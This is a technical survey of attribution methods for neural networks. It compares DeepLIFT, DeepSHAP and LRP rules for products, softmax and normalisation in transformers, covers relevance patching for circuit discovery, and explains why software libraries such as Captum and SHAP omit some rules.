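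These results also qualify Ancona and colleagues' advice against using DeepLIFT on LSTMs. Arras and colleagues object that the earlier comparison used the ordinary gradient at products, which breaks conservation, so its results for LRP on LSTMs are inconclusive. They cite a later study by Poerner and colleagues in which LRP and DeepLIFT, both treating the gate as a weight, performed best on a grammar task.

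### The symmetric split

The equal split is a special case of a rule that works for any baseline. Suppose that we switch the factors from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time. If a changes first, it contributes Δa·b0. If it changes second, it contributes Δa·b. Averaging the two orders, and doing the same for b, gives

C(a) = Δa · (b + b0)/2 and C(b) = Δb · (a + a0)/2

Each factor's multiplier is therefore the mean of the other factor's actual and baseline values. The contributions sum to ab − a0·b0, because each factor receives half of the joint effect. These contributions are the Shapley values of a game with players a and b. Integrated gradients gives the same result for a product on its own, because the average of b along a straight line from b0 to b is also (b + b0)/2.

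When both baseline values are zero, each factor gets ab/2, the equal split. But gates rarely have a baseline of zero, since a sigmoid gives 0.5 when its input is zero. For example, if a gate rises from 0.5 to 0.9 while its signal rises from 0 to 2, the product rises from 0 to 1.8.

| Treatment | Gate | Signal | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Equal split | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
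| Gate as a fixed weight | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Symmetric split | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.8 |

The equal split gives the gate as much credit as the signal, although the gate was already half open at the baseline. The symmetric split takes this into account. Treating the gate as fixed gives a complete attribution here only because the signal's baseline is zero. If the baseline were s0 instead, multiplying the signal's change by the gate's actual value would miss the term s0·Δg, where Δg is the change in the gate.

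### DeepSHAP and Shapley values of components

DeepSHAP generalises this idea. Lundberg and Lee proposed computing the Shapley values of each small component of a network, dividing them by the changes in the component's inputs to get multipliers, and combining the multipliers using DeepLIFT's chain rule. They listed linear steps, max-pooling and single-input activation functions as components whose Shapley values can be computed exactly. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2019) extended the method to any component whose Shapley values can be computed or approximated, including a tree-based model that takes its inputs from a neural network. For a product of two factors, the Shapley values are the symmetric split.

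Chen and colleagues also changed how DeepSHAP uses baselines. The original version used the average input as a single baseline, whereas theirs computes scores for each baseline separately and then averages the scores. This matters for products. If the baselines for (a, b) are (0, 2) and (2, 0), their average is (1, 1), which gives a product of 1, but each actual baseline gives 0. With the newer version, the scores sum to the output minus the average output over the baselines, according to the documentation for SHAP, the software library that includes DeepSHAP.

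As with RevealCancel, the chain rule can still combine exact values for the components into inexact values for the network, so *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* describes DeepSHAP's estimates as biased. Softmax is an example. It turns a list of numbers into positive weights that sum to 1 by replacing each number z with exp(z) and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. DeepSHAP can treat this as a one-input function (exp), a sum and a division. If two inputs rise from (0, 0) to (ln 3, ln 2), their exponentials rise from (1, 1) to (3, 2), and the first weight rises from 1/2 to 3/5.

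- The numerator rises by 2. Its multiplier is the average of 1/5 and 1/2, which is 0.35, so it contributes 0.7.
- The total rises from 2 to 5. Averaged over the two orders, this contributes ½·(3 + 1)·(1/5 − 1/2) = −0.6.
- The first input caused two thirds of the rise in the total and the second one third, so they receive −0.4 and −0.2 of this.

The scores are 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and −0.2. They sum to the change of 0.1, so the approximation is complete, but both scores are larger in magnitude than the exact Shapley values of 0.26 and −0.16.

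These scores can also depend on how the softmax is coded. SHAP's *deep_tf.py* first subtracts the largest input from every input to keep the exponentials small. This leaves the softmax's output unchanged but changes the scores in the example to (0, 0.1). The second input then gets a positive score, even though raising it lowers the first weight.

Max-pooling is simpler, because its output is the largest input. In LRP, passing all the relevance to that input conserves the total. SHAP's rule credits a rise in the maximum to the input that is largest now, and a fall to the input that was largest at the baseline. For the earlier example of two inputs that go from (0, 2) to (3, 1), SHAP's rule agrees with DeepLIFT's max-pooling rule, while the exact Shapley values agree with DeepLIFT's maxout rule. Lundberg and Lee showed that sorting the inputs makes the exact values practical to compute, because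 the time for M inputs then grows as M² instead of M·2ᴹ.

### Attention and normalisation

A transformer represents each token, a word or part of a word, as a list of numbers. Attention lets each position collect information from others. An attention head uses linear steps to compute a query q, a key k and a value v for each position, and then combines them:

- The match score between positions j and i is z_ji = q_j · k_i / √d, where d is the length of the keys.
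- A softmax over i turns the match scores into attention weights a_ji.
- The output is the weighted sum o_j = Σi a_ji·v_i.

A head therefore contains a product, a softmax and another product. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, with a tiny constant ε in the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

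*XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) showed that gradient × input breaks conservation at both places. In an attention head, the vectors that the head averages also determine the averaging weights, so gradient × input counts some of their effects more than once. The paper also proved that, for suitably centred inputs, the error is twice the covariance between the match scores and those vectors, multiplied by the gradient of the network's output.

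Gradient × input loses nearly all the relevance at a normalisation layer. Doubling every input leaves the output almost unchanged, so the scores must sum to nearly zero. The fraction of relevance that remains is exactly ε/(ε + variance), or about one millionth if the variance is 1 and ε is 10⁻⁶.

For example, RMSNorm divides the inputs (1, 7) by their root mean square, 5, which gives (0.2, 1.4). For the second output, 1.4, gradient × input assigns the inputs scores of −0.028 and 0.028. The second input's score is small because its effect on the divisor almost cancels its direct effect.

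### Holding weights and scales fixed

Ali and colleagues' solution is to treat the attention weights and the divisor as constants. Both operations then become linear, and the basic LRP rule applies. In an attention head, each value receives relevance in proportion to its term in the weighted sum:

R(v_i) = Σj (a_ji·v_i / o_j) · R(o_j)

The rule applies to each component of the vectors separately. It assigns credit to the content the head copied and none to the queries and keys, which determine what the head copies. A word that only directs a head's attention to another word therefore gets no credit from that head. The rule is complete at this step, because the terms in the sum add up to the output.

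For normalisation, the rule keeps each input's share of the normalised value and ignores the input's effect on the scale. In the example it gives (0, 1.4), which is complete. But it cannot show that raising the first input from 1 to 7 would raise the divisor to 7 and lower the second output from 1.4 to 1. Full layer normalisation also subtracts the mean. This step is linear, so the basic LRP rule handles it.

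The method amounts to gradient × input on a network whose weights and divisors are held constant. Ali and colleagues found that its scores summed to nearly the model's output, and said the gap came mainly from biases in the linear layers.

Activation functions can add a second gap. Like SiLU, GELU, which many transformers use, has a slope that differs from f(z)/z, the factor LRP uses in place of the derivative. GELU is defined as z·Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, so its factor is Φ(z).

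GELU multiplies its input z by a gate that depends on z. The f(z)/z rule treats this gate as a weight, which conserves relevance but ignores how z changes the gate. According to Arras and colleagues' 2025 paper on transformers, early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method left this rule out.

### Sending relevance through the softmax

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, wanted queries and keys to receive scores too. Their method keeps the f(z)/z factor and the fixed divisor, but splits relevance equally at both products in an attention head. For the product of weights and values, this gives

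R(a_ji) = Σp [a_ji·v_ip / (2·o_jp)] · R(o_jp)

where p runs over the components of the value vector. The formula for a value v_ip has the same terms but sums over j. Without the 2, weights and values would each receive the whole output, which is the double counting that some earlier versions of LRP for transformers suffered from. The query–key product works in the same way. Both steps are complete apart from a small stabiliser, but neither takes account of which factor was further from its baseline.

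For the softmax between the two products, Achtibat and colleagues use the ordinary derivative. The derivative of weight a_k with respect to match score z_i is a_i·(1 − a_i) if k = i, and −a_k·a_i otherwise. Multiplying by z_i, dividing by a_k, and adding up the relevance from all the weights gives

R(z_i) = z_i · (R(a_i) − a_i · Σk R(a_k))

This rule keeps the competition between positions, because relevance for one weight counts against the other match scores. The rule is not complete, and Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing relevance to a hidden bias because a softmax over N positions gives each a weight of 1/N even when all the match scores are zero.

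An attention head with two positions shows how the methods differ. Its query is 1, its keys are ln 3 and 0, and its values are 4 and 0, with d = 1. The match scores are then ln 3 and 0, the weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 3. Every method in the table assigns zero to the second position's key and value. The last row uses a baseline of zero for the query, keys and values.

| Method | First value | Query | First key | Sum |
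|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 0.824 | 0.824 | 4.648 |
| Attention weights held fixed | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 1.912 |
| Shapley values of each component | 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3 |

AttnLRP assigns half the output, 1.5, to the attention weights, but only 0.412 passes through the softmax. The hidden bias absorbs the other 1.088, more than a third of the output.

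The loss of relevance is greatest when attention is most concentrated. Suppose the first key is 10 instead of ln 3, so that the first weight is almost 1 and the output almost 4. The value receives 2, but the saturated softmax passes only about 0.001 to the query and key, even though setting the key to zero would halve the output. No input caused the default weight of 0.5, but this default cannot account for all the missing relevance. The component-wise Shapley values are 3 for the value and 1 for the query and key together.

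*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* similarly objects that the softmax's local slope can miss the large effect of removing an input. It also argues that LRP spreads relevance evenly when attention is uniform, even if all the features are close to zero. The second criticism does not fit AttnLRP's softmax rule, which assigns no relevance to a match score of zero.

Another weakness is that the rule depends on the absolute size of the match scores. Adding 1 to both scores in the first example leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the relevance of the scores from (0.412, 0) to (0.787, −0.375).

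Achtibat and colleagues did not force the softmax to be complete, partly because doing so can produce extremely large scores. Earlier methods passed relevance through the softmax unchanged or shared the bias equally among the match scores. Either approach can assign relevance to a match score of zero, and the next rule down then divides that relevance by zero plus a tiny stabiliser. In one example with a language model, scores reached a magnitude of about 10¹⁵, whereas AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4. For image transformers, Achtibat and colleagues recommend skipping the softmax, as Ali and colleagues do, if speed matters.

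These rules are still used. For models that handle both images and text, *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies separate rules to the softmax and the attention–value product, and passes relevance through normalisation unchanged. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) instead assigns rules to the elementary operations that make up such layers, so one set of rules can cover many architectures.

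Even if every operation conserves relevance, the scores for the words may not add up to the output. A transformer also receives the order of its tokens through a positional encoding, such as a vector added to each token's embedding. *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing LRP methods for transformers don't give this encoding its own score, which violates conservation and hides any part of a prediction that depends on a word's position.

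## Do simplified rules work in language models?

AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax. Ali and colleagues' rule, which some papers call CP-LRP, skips that step by holding the attention weights fixed. This is simpler, but whether it makes the scores worse depends on the test.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

One way to check attributions is to remove each input in turn and measure how much the output changes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* compares both rules with these leave-one-out scores. It uses versions of BERT-base (a 12-layer transformer from 2018) trained to classify the sentiment of single sentences (the SST dataset) or whole film reviews (IMDB). For each text, the experiment masks one token at a time, records the change in the predicted class's score, and correlates these changes with the attributions.

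A second test removes tokens cumulatively, once from least to most relevant and once in the reverse order. If the attributions rank the tokens well, the output should stay close to the original for much longer in the first case, so a larger gap between the two output curves indicates better attributions.

| Method | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal gap, SST | Removal gap, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
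| Leave-one-out itself | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |

Holding the attention weights fixed more than doubles the correlation on SST but hardly changes it on IMDB. The paper concludes that the softmax rule is a major source of error. However, the fixed-weight rule also gives the values all of the product's relevance instead of the half that AttnLRP gives them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the softmax rule.

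The paper also tries skipping the softmax in only some layers. On SST, changing only the tenth layer raises the correlation from 0.22 to 0.32, the largest gain from any single layer. Changing layers 7 to 12 raises it to 0.55, slightly above the 0.52 from changing all twelve. The paper infers that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers.

The IMDB results fit this less well. Skipping the softmax in the last two layers lowers the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while skipping it in the first seven raises the correlation to 0.30. These differences are small, but they don't support a general rule about late layers.

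The paper also points out that AttnLRP's equal split at products can give different scores to networks that multiply the same quantities in a different order. It tests this on a trained network that uses attention without a softmax. The attention output is then a product of three matrices, QKᵀV, which a program can compute as (QKᵀ)V or as Q(KᵀV). Both versions have the same weights and classify shrunken MNIST digits with 85% accuracy.

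AttnLRP's scores for the two versions have a correlation of only 0.79, whereas integrated gradients gives identical scores. Despite this invariance, integrated gradients has a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, while AttnLRP has 0.07 on one version and −0.07 on the other. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this particular regrouping, so the experiment does not show how much the problem affects standard models.

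### Is leave-one-out a fair standard?

Leave-one-out misses inputs that can substitute for each other, such as the two positions that share an attention head's weight in Edin and colleagues' example. Suppose the head's weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. The output is 1, and it falls to 0 only if we mask both of the first two positions.

| Method | First value | Second value | Sum |
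|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AttnLRP | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Attention weights fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

AttnLRP sends the other half of the relevance to the attention weights, but none of it passes through the softmax. Raising one position's match score shifts weight to it from another position with an identical value, so the derivative of the output with respect to that score is zero. The fixed-weight rule is furthest from leave-one-out in this example, but of the three methods, only its scores add up to the effect of removing both positions.

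Edin and colleagues looked for such cases in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Among the most influential 1% of attention weights, they counted cases where at least two positions had weights above 0.01 and nearly equal effects on the output per unit of weight. Every input contained such cases, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

They compare the situation to a firing squad, an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. If two soldiers fire and either shot would kill, stopping one soldier would not prevent the death, but it would be wrong to conclude that neither is responsible. In their view, the right standard depends on the causal question. Leave-one-out is the right way to measure what deleting one word would do, but finding which words support a prediction may require measuring the effect of removing several together.

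The removal test gives another reason not to treat leave-one-out as ground truth. On IMDB, leave-one-out's gap is less than half that of either LRP rule. This may be partly because the test removes blocks of 16 tokens, while leave-one-out removes one token at a time. Long reviews also tend to be repetitive, so removing one word often has little effect.

The removal test also ranks the two LRP rules differently on the two datasets, with AttnLRP slightly ahead on SST and the fixed-weight rule ahead on IMDB. A mixture that kept the softmax derivative in the first two layers and dropped it in the other ten did better than either rule on SST, with a gap of 0.95 and a correlation with leave-one-out of 0.53.

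### Tests that favour AttnLRP

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the rules on mistakes that language models made in standard benchmarks. They located the first wrong token in an answer, found a token that would have led the model toward the right answer, and attributed the difference between the two tokens' scores to the words of the prompt. They then masked the words with the highest attributions until the model no longer preferred the wrong token.

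| Method | Average tokens masked | Mistakes fixed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| Attention weights fixed | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

The test covered 60 mistakes. In one example, a prompt asked for a travel plan in Shakespearean style without commas, and the model wrote a comma. The gradient gave its highest scores to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean". Both LRP rules put more weight on the words that banned commas, and AttnLRP did so a little more sharply.

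Tan and colleagues chose AttnLRP for their study but describe its lead over the fixed-weight rule as marginal. They add that the gap was also small in Achtibat and colleagues' original benchmarks.

AttnLRP's lead over methods without LRP rules is much larger. Edin and colleagues tested it on five Llama and Qwen models and six text classification datasets. They measured comprehensiveness, or how far the prediction falls when one removes the highest-scoring words. AttnLRP beat gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset. On Llama-3.1 8B with film reviews, for example, AttnLRP scored 0.72, compared with 0.34, 0.41 and 0.48 for the other three.

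That lead could come from any of AttnLRP's rules. A different experiment by Edin and colleagues helps to separate them. Their own method, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), makes three changes to backpropagation:

- It holds the divisor in each normalisation layer constant.
- It halves the gradient at three products: query times key, attention weight times value, and the gate in the fully connected layers.
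- It computes the softmax derivative as if the attention weights were more evenly spread, so that the effects of redundant positions no longer cancel.

They removed each change in turn, on five models and the same six datasets. The table shows averages over all 30 combinations. Sufficiency measures how far the prediction falls when one keeps only the highest-scoring words, so lower is better.

| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
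|---|---|---|
| All three changes | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Ordinary gradient at normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| No halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Ordinary gradient at the softmax | 0.66 | 0.32 |

Leaving out the rule for normalisation or products does much more harm than leaving out the special treatment of the softmax. The version without that special treatment is close to AttnLRP, since it has a fixed divisor, halved products and an ordinary softmax derivative. None of the versions drops the softmax derivative altogether, so the experiment does not test the fixed-weight rule.

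The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is an exception to the averages. Using the ordinary gradient at normalisation improved comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets, though it worsened sufficiency on most of them.

Halving is only a rough correction. Edin and colleagues point out that it is right if both factors depend fully on whatever is perturbed. But a layer's input is a sum of outputs from many earlier components. If one of these components affects the query much more than the key, halving gives it the wrong share of the attribution.

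In some models, the choice of softmax rule hardly matters. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applies LRP to models of biological cells. In one of them, STATE, replacing AttnLRP with the fixed-weight rule gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.999 when the relevance scores came from the same cells and 0.946 when they came from all cells.

AttnLRP's full rules can also be useful in an application without being necessary for it. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses them to adjust a model's keys and values while it writes, so that more of the relevance falls on the image or sound and less on the text. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that describes images, this reduced the share of captions that mentioned an absent object from 52% to 42.7%. Recall, the share of objects in the images that the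 captions mentioned, also fell, from 75.2% to 72%. The paper does not compare softmax rules, so this result does not show that passing relevance through the softmax contributed to the improvement.

### Activation patching and attribution patching

All the tests so far involve scores for a model's inputs, such as words or pixels. Researchers who study how a model works internally need scores for its components, which they can check more directly by activation patching. They run the model on an original prompt and on a patch prompt that differs in some chosen respect. They then repeat the original run with one component's activation copied from the patch run. The resulting change in the output is that component's effect.

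Every component needs its own run. For GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, patching three kinds of component at each of 15 tokens takes 540 runs. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together:

estimated effect = (patch activation − original activation) × gradient at the original activation

This takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass. Apart from the sign, it is gradient × input with the patch activation as the baseline, so it has the same weaknesses.

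*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps this formula but replaces the gradient with the modified derivative from LRP. The method holds the normalisation divisor constant, uses f(z)/z at activation functions and halves the gradient at multiplicative gates. It still needs two forward passes and one backward pass.

The RMSNorm example from the discussion of normalisation shows how this can help. The inputs are (1, 7), the divisor is 5 and the second output is 1.4. The table gives the change in that output from patching a single input.

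| Patch | True effect | Attribution patching | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second input from 7 to 0 | −1.4 | −0.028 | −1.4 |
| First input from 1 to 7 | −0.4 | −0.168 | 0 |

Holding the divisor constant makes RelP's estimate exact for the first patch. But its estimate for the second patch is zero, because the first input affects this output only through the divisor.

RelP does not reduce the thresholding error at a ReLU, because f(z)/z equals the slope there. In network A, ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)), patching the first hidden unit from 3 to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0. Attribution patching and RelP both estimate a fall of 3.

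### How well does RelP match activation patching?

Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on a standard task in which a model must complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". In the patch prompt, the two names swap roles. The researchers used 100 pairs of prompts and eight models, and correlated both estimates with the results of activation patching.

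They patched the outputs of the attention layers, the outputs of the fully connected layers (MLPs), and the residual stream, which is the running total that every layer adds its output to. In the table, AtP stands for attribution patching.

| Model | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP | MLP, AtP | MLP, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
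| GPT-2 Medium | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 |

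RelP is clearly better than ordinary gradients for the residual stream in every model, and for MLP outputs in every model except Gemma2-2B, where the gap is small. For attention outputs, ordinary gradients do nearly as well in five of the eight models and slightly better in GPT-2 Small. The difference is large only in GPT-2 Large and Qwen2-7B.

These gains came from very few rules. The five GPT-2 and Pythia models have no multiplicative gates, and Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention in any model. In these five, RelP therefore differs from attribution patching only at normalisation layers and activation functions. Jafari and colleagues did not test these two rules separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

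The weakest results are for Qwen2-7B, the largest model, where even RelP's correlations are only 0.55 to 0.62. The near-perfect correlations for small models may not hold for much larger ones, though one model is not enough to show that RelP gets worse with size.

Jafari and colleagues also compared RelP with integrated gradients for finding circuits, which are small sets of components that carry out a particular task. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, and the components were features that a separate network had extracted from the model's activations. Circuits found with RelP preserved about as much of the model's performance as those found with ten-step integrated gradients.

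### Which rules do researchers choose for circuits?

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of RelP that also holds the attention weights fixed. Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing work, which the paper cites as a precedent, likewise holds attention patterns and normalisation fixed. Fixing the attention weights makes the effects that pass through attention linear for a given prompt, but the resulting circuit cannot show why a head attended to a position.

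| Method | Normalisation divisor | Activation function | Gate product | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | Fixed | f(z)/z | Halved | Products halved, ordinary softmax derivative |
| RelP, original version | Fixed | f(z)/z | Halved | Ordinary gradient |
| RelP with fixed attention | Fixed | f(z)/z | Halved | Weights fixed |
| GIM | Fixed | Ordinary gradient | Halved | Products halved, flattened softmax derivative |

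Arora and colleagues prove that their version is complete if one also halves the gradient at each gated MLP. With the other nonlinear parts held constant, a gated MLP multiplies two linear functions of its input, so doubling the input quadruples the output. The halving is the k = 2 case of the formula that Hesse and colleagues used for integrated gradients.

In experiments on the subject–verb task with Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. RelP produced smaller circuits than integrated gradients in almost all the settings tested, and it used one backward pass where integrated gradients used ten.

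For larger components, RelP still did better than integrated gradients on average but only tied with plain attribution patching. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, a set of tests for circuit-finding methods, uses whole attention heads and MLPs as components. One of its measures is the average distance between the circuit's performance and the full model's, so lower is better. Over five tasks, RelP and plain attribution patching both averaged 0.08, compared with 0.10 and 0.16 for the two best versions of integrated gradients and 0.74 for random circuits. RelP did better than plain attribution patching on the harder set of science questions (0.15 against 0.18) and worse on the easier set (0.15 against 0.11).

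The tie may be partly due to the measure. Edin and colleagues note that they and the benchmark's developers calculated it from the absolute values of the scores, so it cannot show whether a method distinguishes helpful components from harmful ones. The benchmark's other main measure keeps the signs, and higher values are better. On that measure, GIM averaged 2.13 and plain attribution patching averaged 0.93. GIM also clearly led integrated gradients on the signed measure but had no lead on the unsigned one.

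Other researchers have adopted the version with fixed attention. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the same rules as Arora and colleagues but computes the gradient on the altered prompt, because it patches activations from the clean prompt into the altered run.

Tan and colleagues instead build their circuits from AttnLRP, measuring how much relevance flows from each token's hidden state in one layer to each hidden state in a lower layer. They first run a backward pass and store the gradient at every hidden state. For each state in the upper layer, they multiply the state by its stored gradient, add up the products and propagate the sum back to the lower layer using the same modified derivatives. Gradient × input at each lower-layer state then gives the strength of its connection to the upper-layer state.

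This would take a separate backward pass for every token, but processing several copies of the prompt side by side, each with a different starting token, is faster. For a 754-token prompt on Qwen3-0.6B, running 16 copies together cut the time from 2.63 to 0.63 seconds. The scores and graphs helped explain some of the models' mistakes but not others.

The least favourable result for RelP comes from Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They studied how a user's suggestion that someone is in the wrong affects a model's reasoning about an ethical dilemma. They trained a small module to edit the activations at every token so that the model would respond as if the suggestion had been added or removed. They then scored each edit by its contribution and checked ten edits per response by removing them one at a time.

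| Score | Gemma-4-E4B | DeepSeek-R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, 16 steps | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| RelP, ordinary gradient through attention | 0.18 | 0.16 |

The numbers are median rank correlations with the effect of removing an edit. RelP did worse than measuring the size of each edit, and Im and colleagues used integrated gradients for their main results.

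The LRP rules may not be to blame. RelP took its derivative at a single point, with no edits in place, but the check removed one edit and kept all the others. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over the whole path between those two states. Comparing RelP with the plain gradient at the same point would show whether the rules helped or hurt.

Because RelP's accuracy varies so much between settings, it is safer to use it to choose components for testing than to rely on its scores alone. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), for example, uses RelP to select candidate neurons for subject–verb agreement, then intervenes on them to check that they affect the model's choice of verb.

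## Why do software libraries leave some rules out?

Most researchers compute attributions with an existing library, so they can compare only the rules it includes. Most libraries that offer DeepLIFT include the Rescale rule but not RevealCancel, largely because Rescale needs only a small change to how a framework computes gradients, while RevealCancel also needs changes to the linear layers.

### Rebuilding the network or overriding the gradient

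One approach, used by kundajelab's DeepLIFT package, is to rebuild a saved model from the package's own layer objects. These compute separate multipliers for positive and negative contributions. The rebuilt model is a second copy of the network, so the developers advise users to check that it gives the same outputs as the original.

The package works only for layers that someone has written a special version of. Its automatic conversion covers dense and convolutional layers with a few common activation functions, in models saved with the Keras framework. The developers tested the current version with TensorFlow 1.14, which dates from 2019.

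The other approach, a gradient override, leaves the network unchanged and replaces the derivative that the framework uses for certain operations. DeepExplain (the library by Ancona and colleagues), SHAP's DeepExplainer and Captum (a PyTorch library) all work this way. PyHealth, a toolkit for medical models, wraps a network's activation modules so that they use DeepLIFT overrides.

An override suits the Rescale rule because a nonlinearity has one input and one output, and the rule needs only their values for the actual input and for the baseline:

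```
forward(x, x0):
    y = f(x)
    y0 = f(x0)
    save x, x0, y, y0

backward(g):
    if |x − x0| < eps:
        return g × f′(x)
    return g × (y − y0) / (x − x0)
```

Here g is the number passed down from the layer above. At network A's output ReLU, g is 1 and the override returns the Rescale ratio of 0.5. The framework's ordinary chain rule then handles the linear step without further changes.

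Captum joins the inputs and the baselines into one batch, so a single forward pass computes both sets of values.

The threshold eps prevents division by zero, but its size also matters because of rounding. Near 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ apart. If a sigmoid's input changes by that much, its output should change by about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸, but 32-bit numbers near the output are 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart. The computed ratio of output change to input change is therefore 0 or 0.5 instead of the true slope of 0.197.

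Captum's default threshold of 10⁻¹⁰ is too small to prevent this, and its documentation suggests adjusting the threshold to the model's numerical precision. The genomics toolkit tangermeme uses 10⁻⁶, according to the code in its *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*.

### What RevealCancel would need

kundajelab's documentation says that RevealCancel "is not easily implemented by overriding gradient operators", but it does not explain why. The likely reason, judging from the package's separate positive and negative multipliers, is that automatic differentiation passes back only one number for each value in the network.

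For a unit's input z, that number is the multiplier of z, and the linear step below multiplies it by each weight. A single number is not enough for RevealCancel, which needs two multipliers for z. In the minimum network at (3, 1), for example, the ReLU's multiplier is 0.83 for the contribution from i1 and 0.5 for the contribution from i2.

An override at the nonlinearity also lacks some information the rule needs. It can use the total change in z, which is 2 in this example, but not the contributions of 3 and −1 that produced it, which are available only at the linear step.

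The linear layers would therefore need overrides too. Each would have to sum its positive and negative contributions separately on the forward pass, then use one of two multipliers for each connection on the backward pass, depending on whether that connection raised or lowered z. In matrix form, this means splitting the weights by sign and computing four matrix products where ordinary backpropagation computes one.

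A programmer could still merge each linear layer with the nonlinearity that follows it. The merged operation would receive and pass down one number per unit, as automatic differentiation requires. But many networks have a normalisation layer, an addition or a pooling layer between the linear layer and the nonlinearity, and each of these would need a version that keeps the two totals separate. Overrides would then lose much of their advantage, which is that they work without specially written layers.

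The R package innsight, which offers both rules, also converts the model first. The code in *R/DeepLift.R* then runs the converted model on the data and on the baseline, and saves each layer's input, pre-activation value and output.

Leaving out RevealCancel can affect the results. *CAFE* (2023), which proposes a method for handling conflicting features, gives an example of a small network with a GELU activation. Rescale, gradient × input and integrated gradients all greatly overestimated how much either input could affect the output, while RevealCancel did not. But RevealCancel does not handle every conflict. In another example, a network that tests whether two inputs agree, RevealCancel and the other standard methods gave both inputs a score of zero.

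Developers also leave rules out for lack of time. The main developer of the DeepLIFT package invites requests for RevealCancel but warns that other projects may take priority. Captum's documentation still listed RevealCancel as planned for a later version in June 2026, almost seven years after the library's first release.

### How the libraries differ

In the table, a dash means the documentation describes no special rule. The "symmetric split" is the rule for products that averages over the two orders in which the factors can be changed.

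| Library | DeepLIFT rules | Products | Max-pooling | Softmax | Baselines per input | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kundajelab's DeepLIFT | Rescale, RevealCancel | – | – | Explains its inputs instead | One or several | Holds for supported layers |
| DeepExplain | Rescale | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient | Ordinary gradient | One, shared by all inputs | Can fail at products and max-pooling |
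| SHAP's DeepExplainer | Rescale | Symmetric split | Whole change to one input | Split into exponential, sum and division | Several | Holds at products and max-pooling |
| Captum | Rescale | Symmetric split | Whole change to one input | Depends on the code | One or several | Optional check |
| tangermeme | Rescale | User must register them | Adapted from Captum | Adapted from Captum | Several | Automatic check |
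| innsight | Rescale, RevealCancel | – | Largest input, or spread evenly | Explains its inputs instead | One, or several with DeepSHAP | Can fail at max-pooling |

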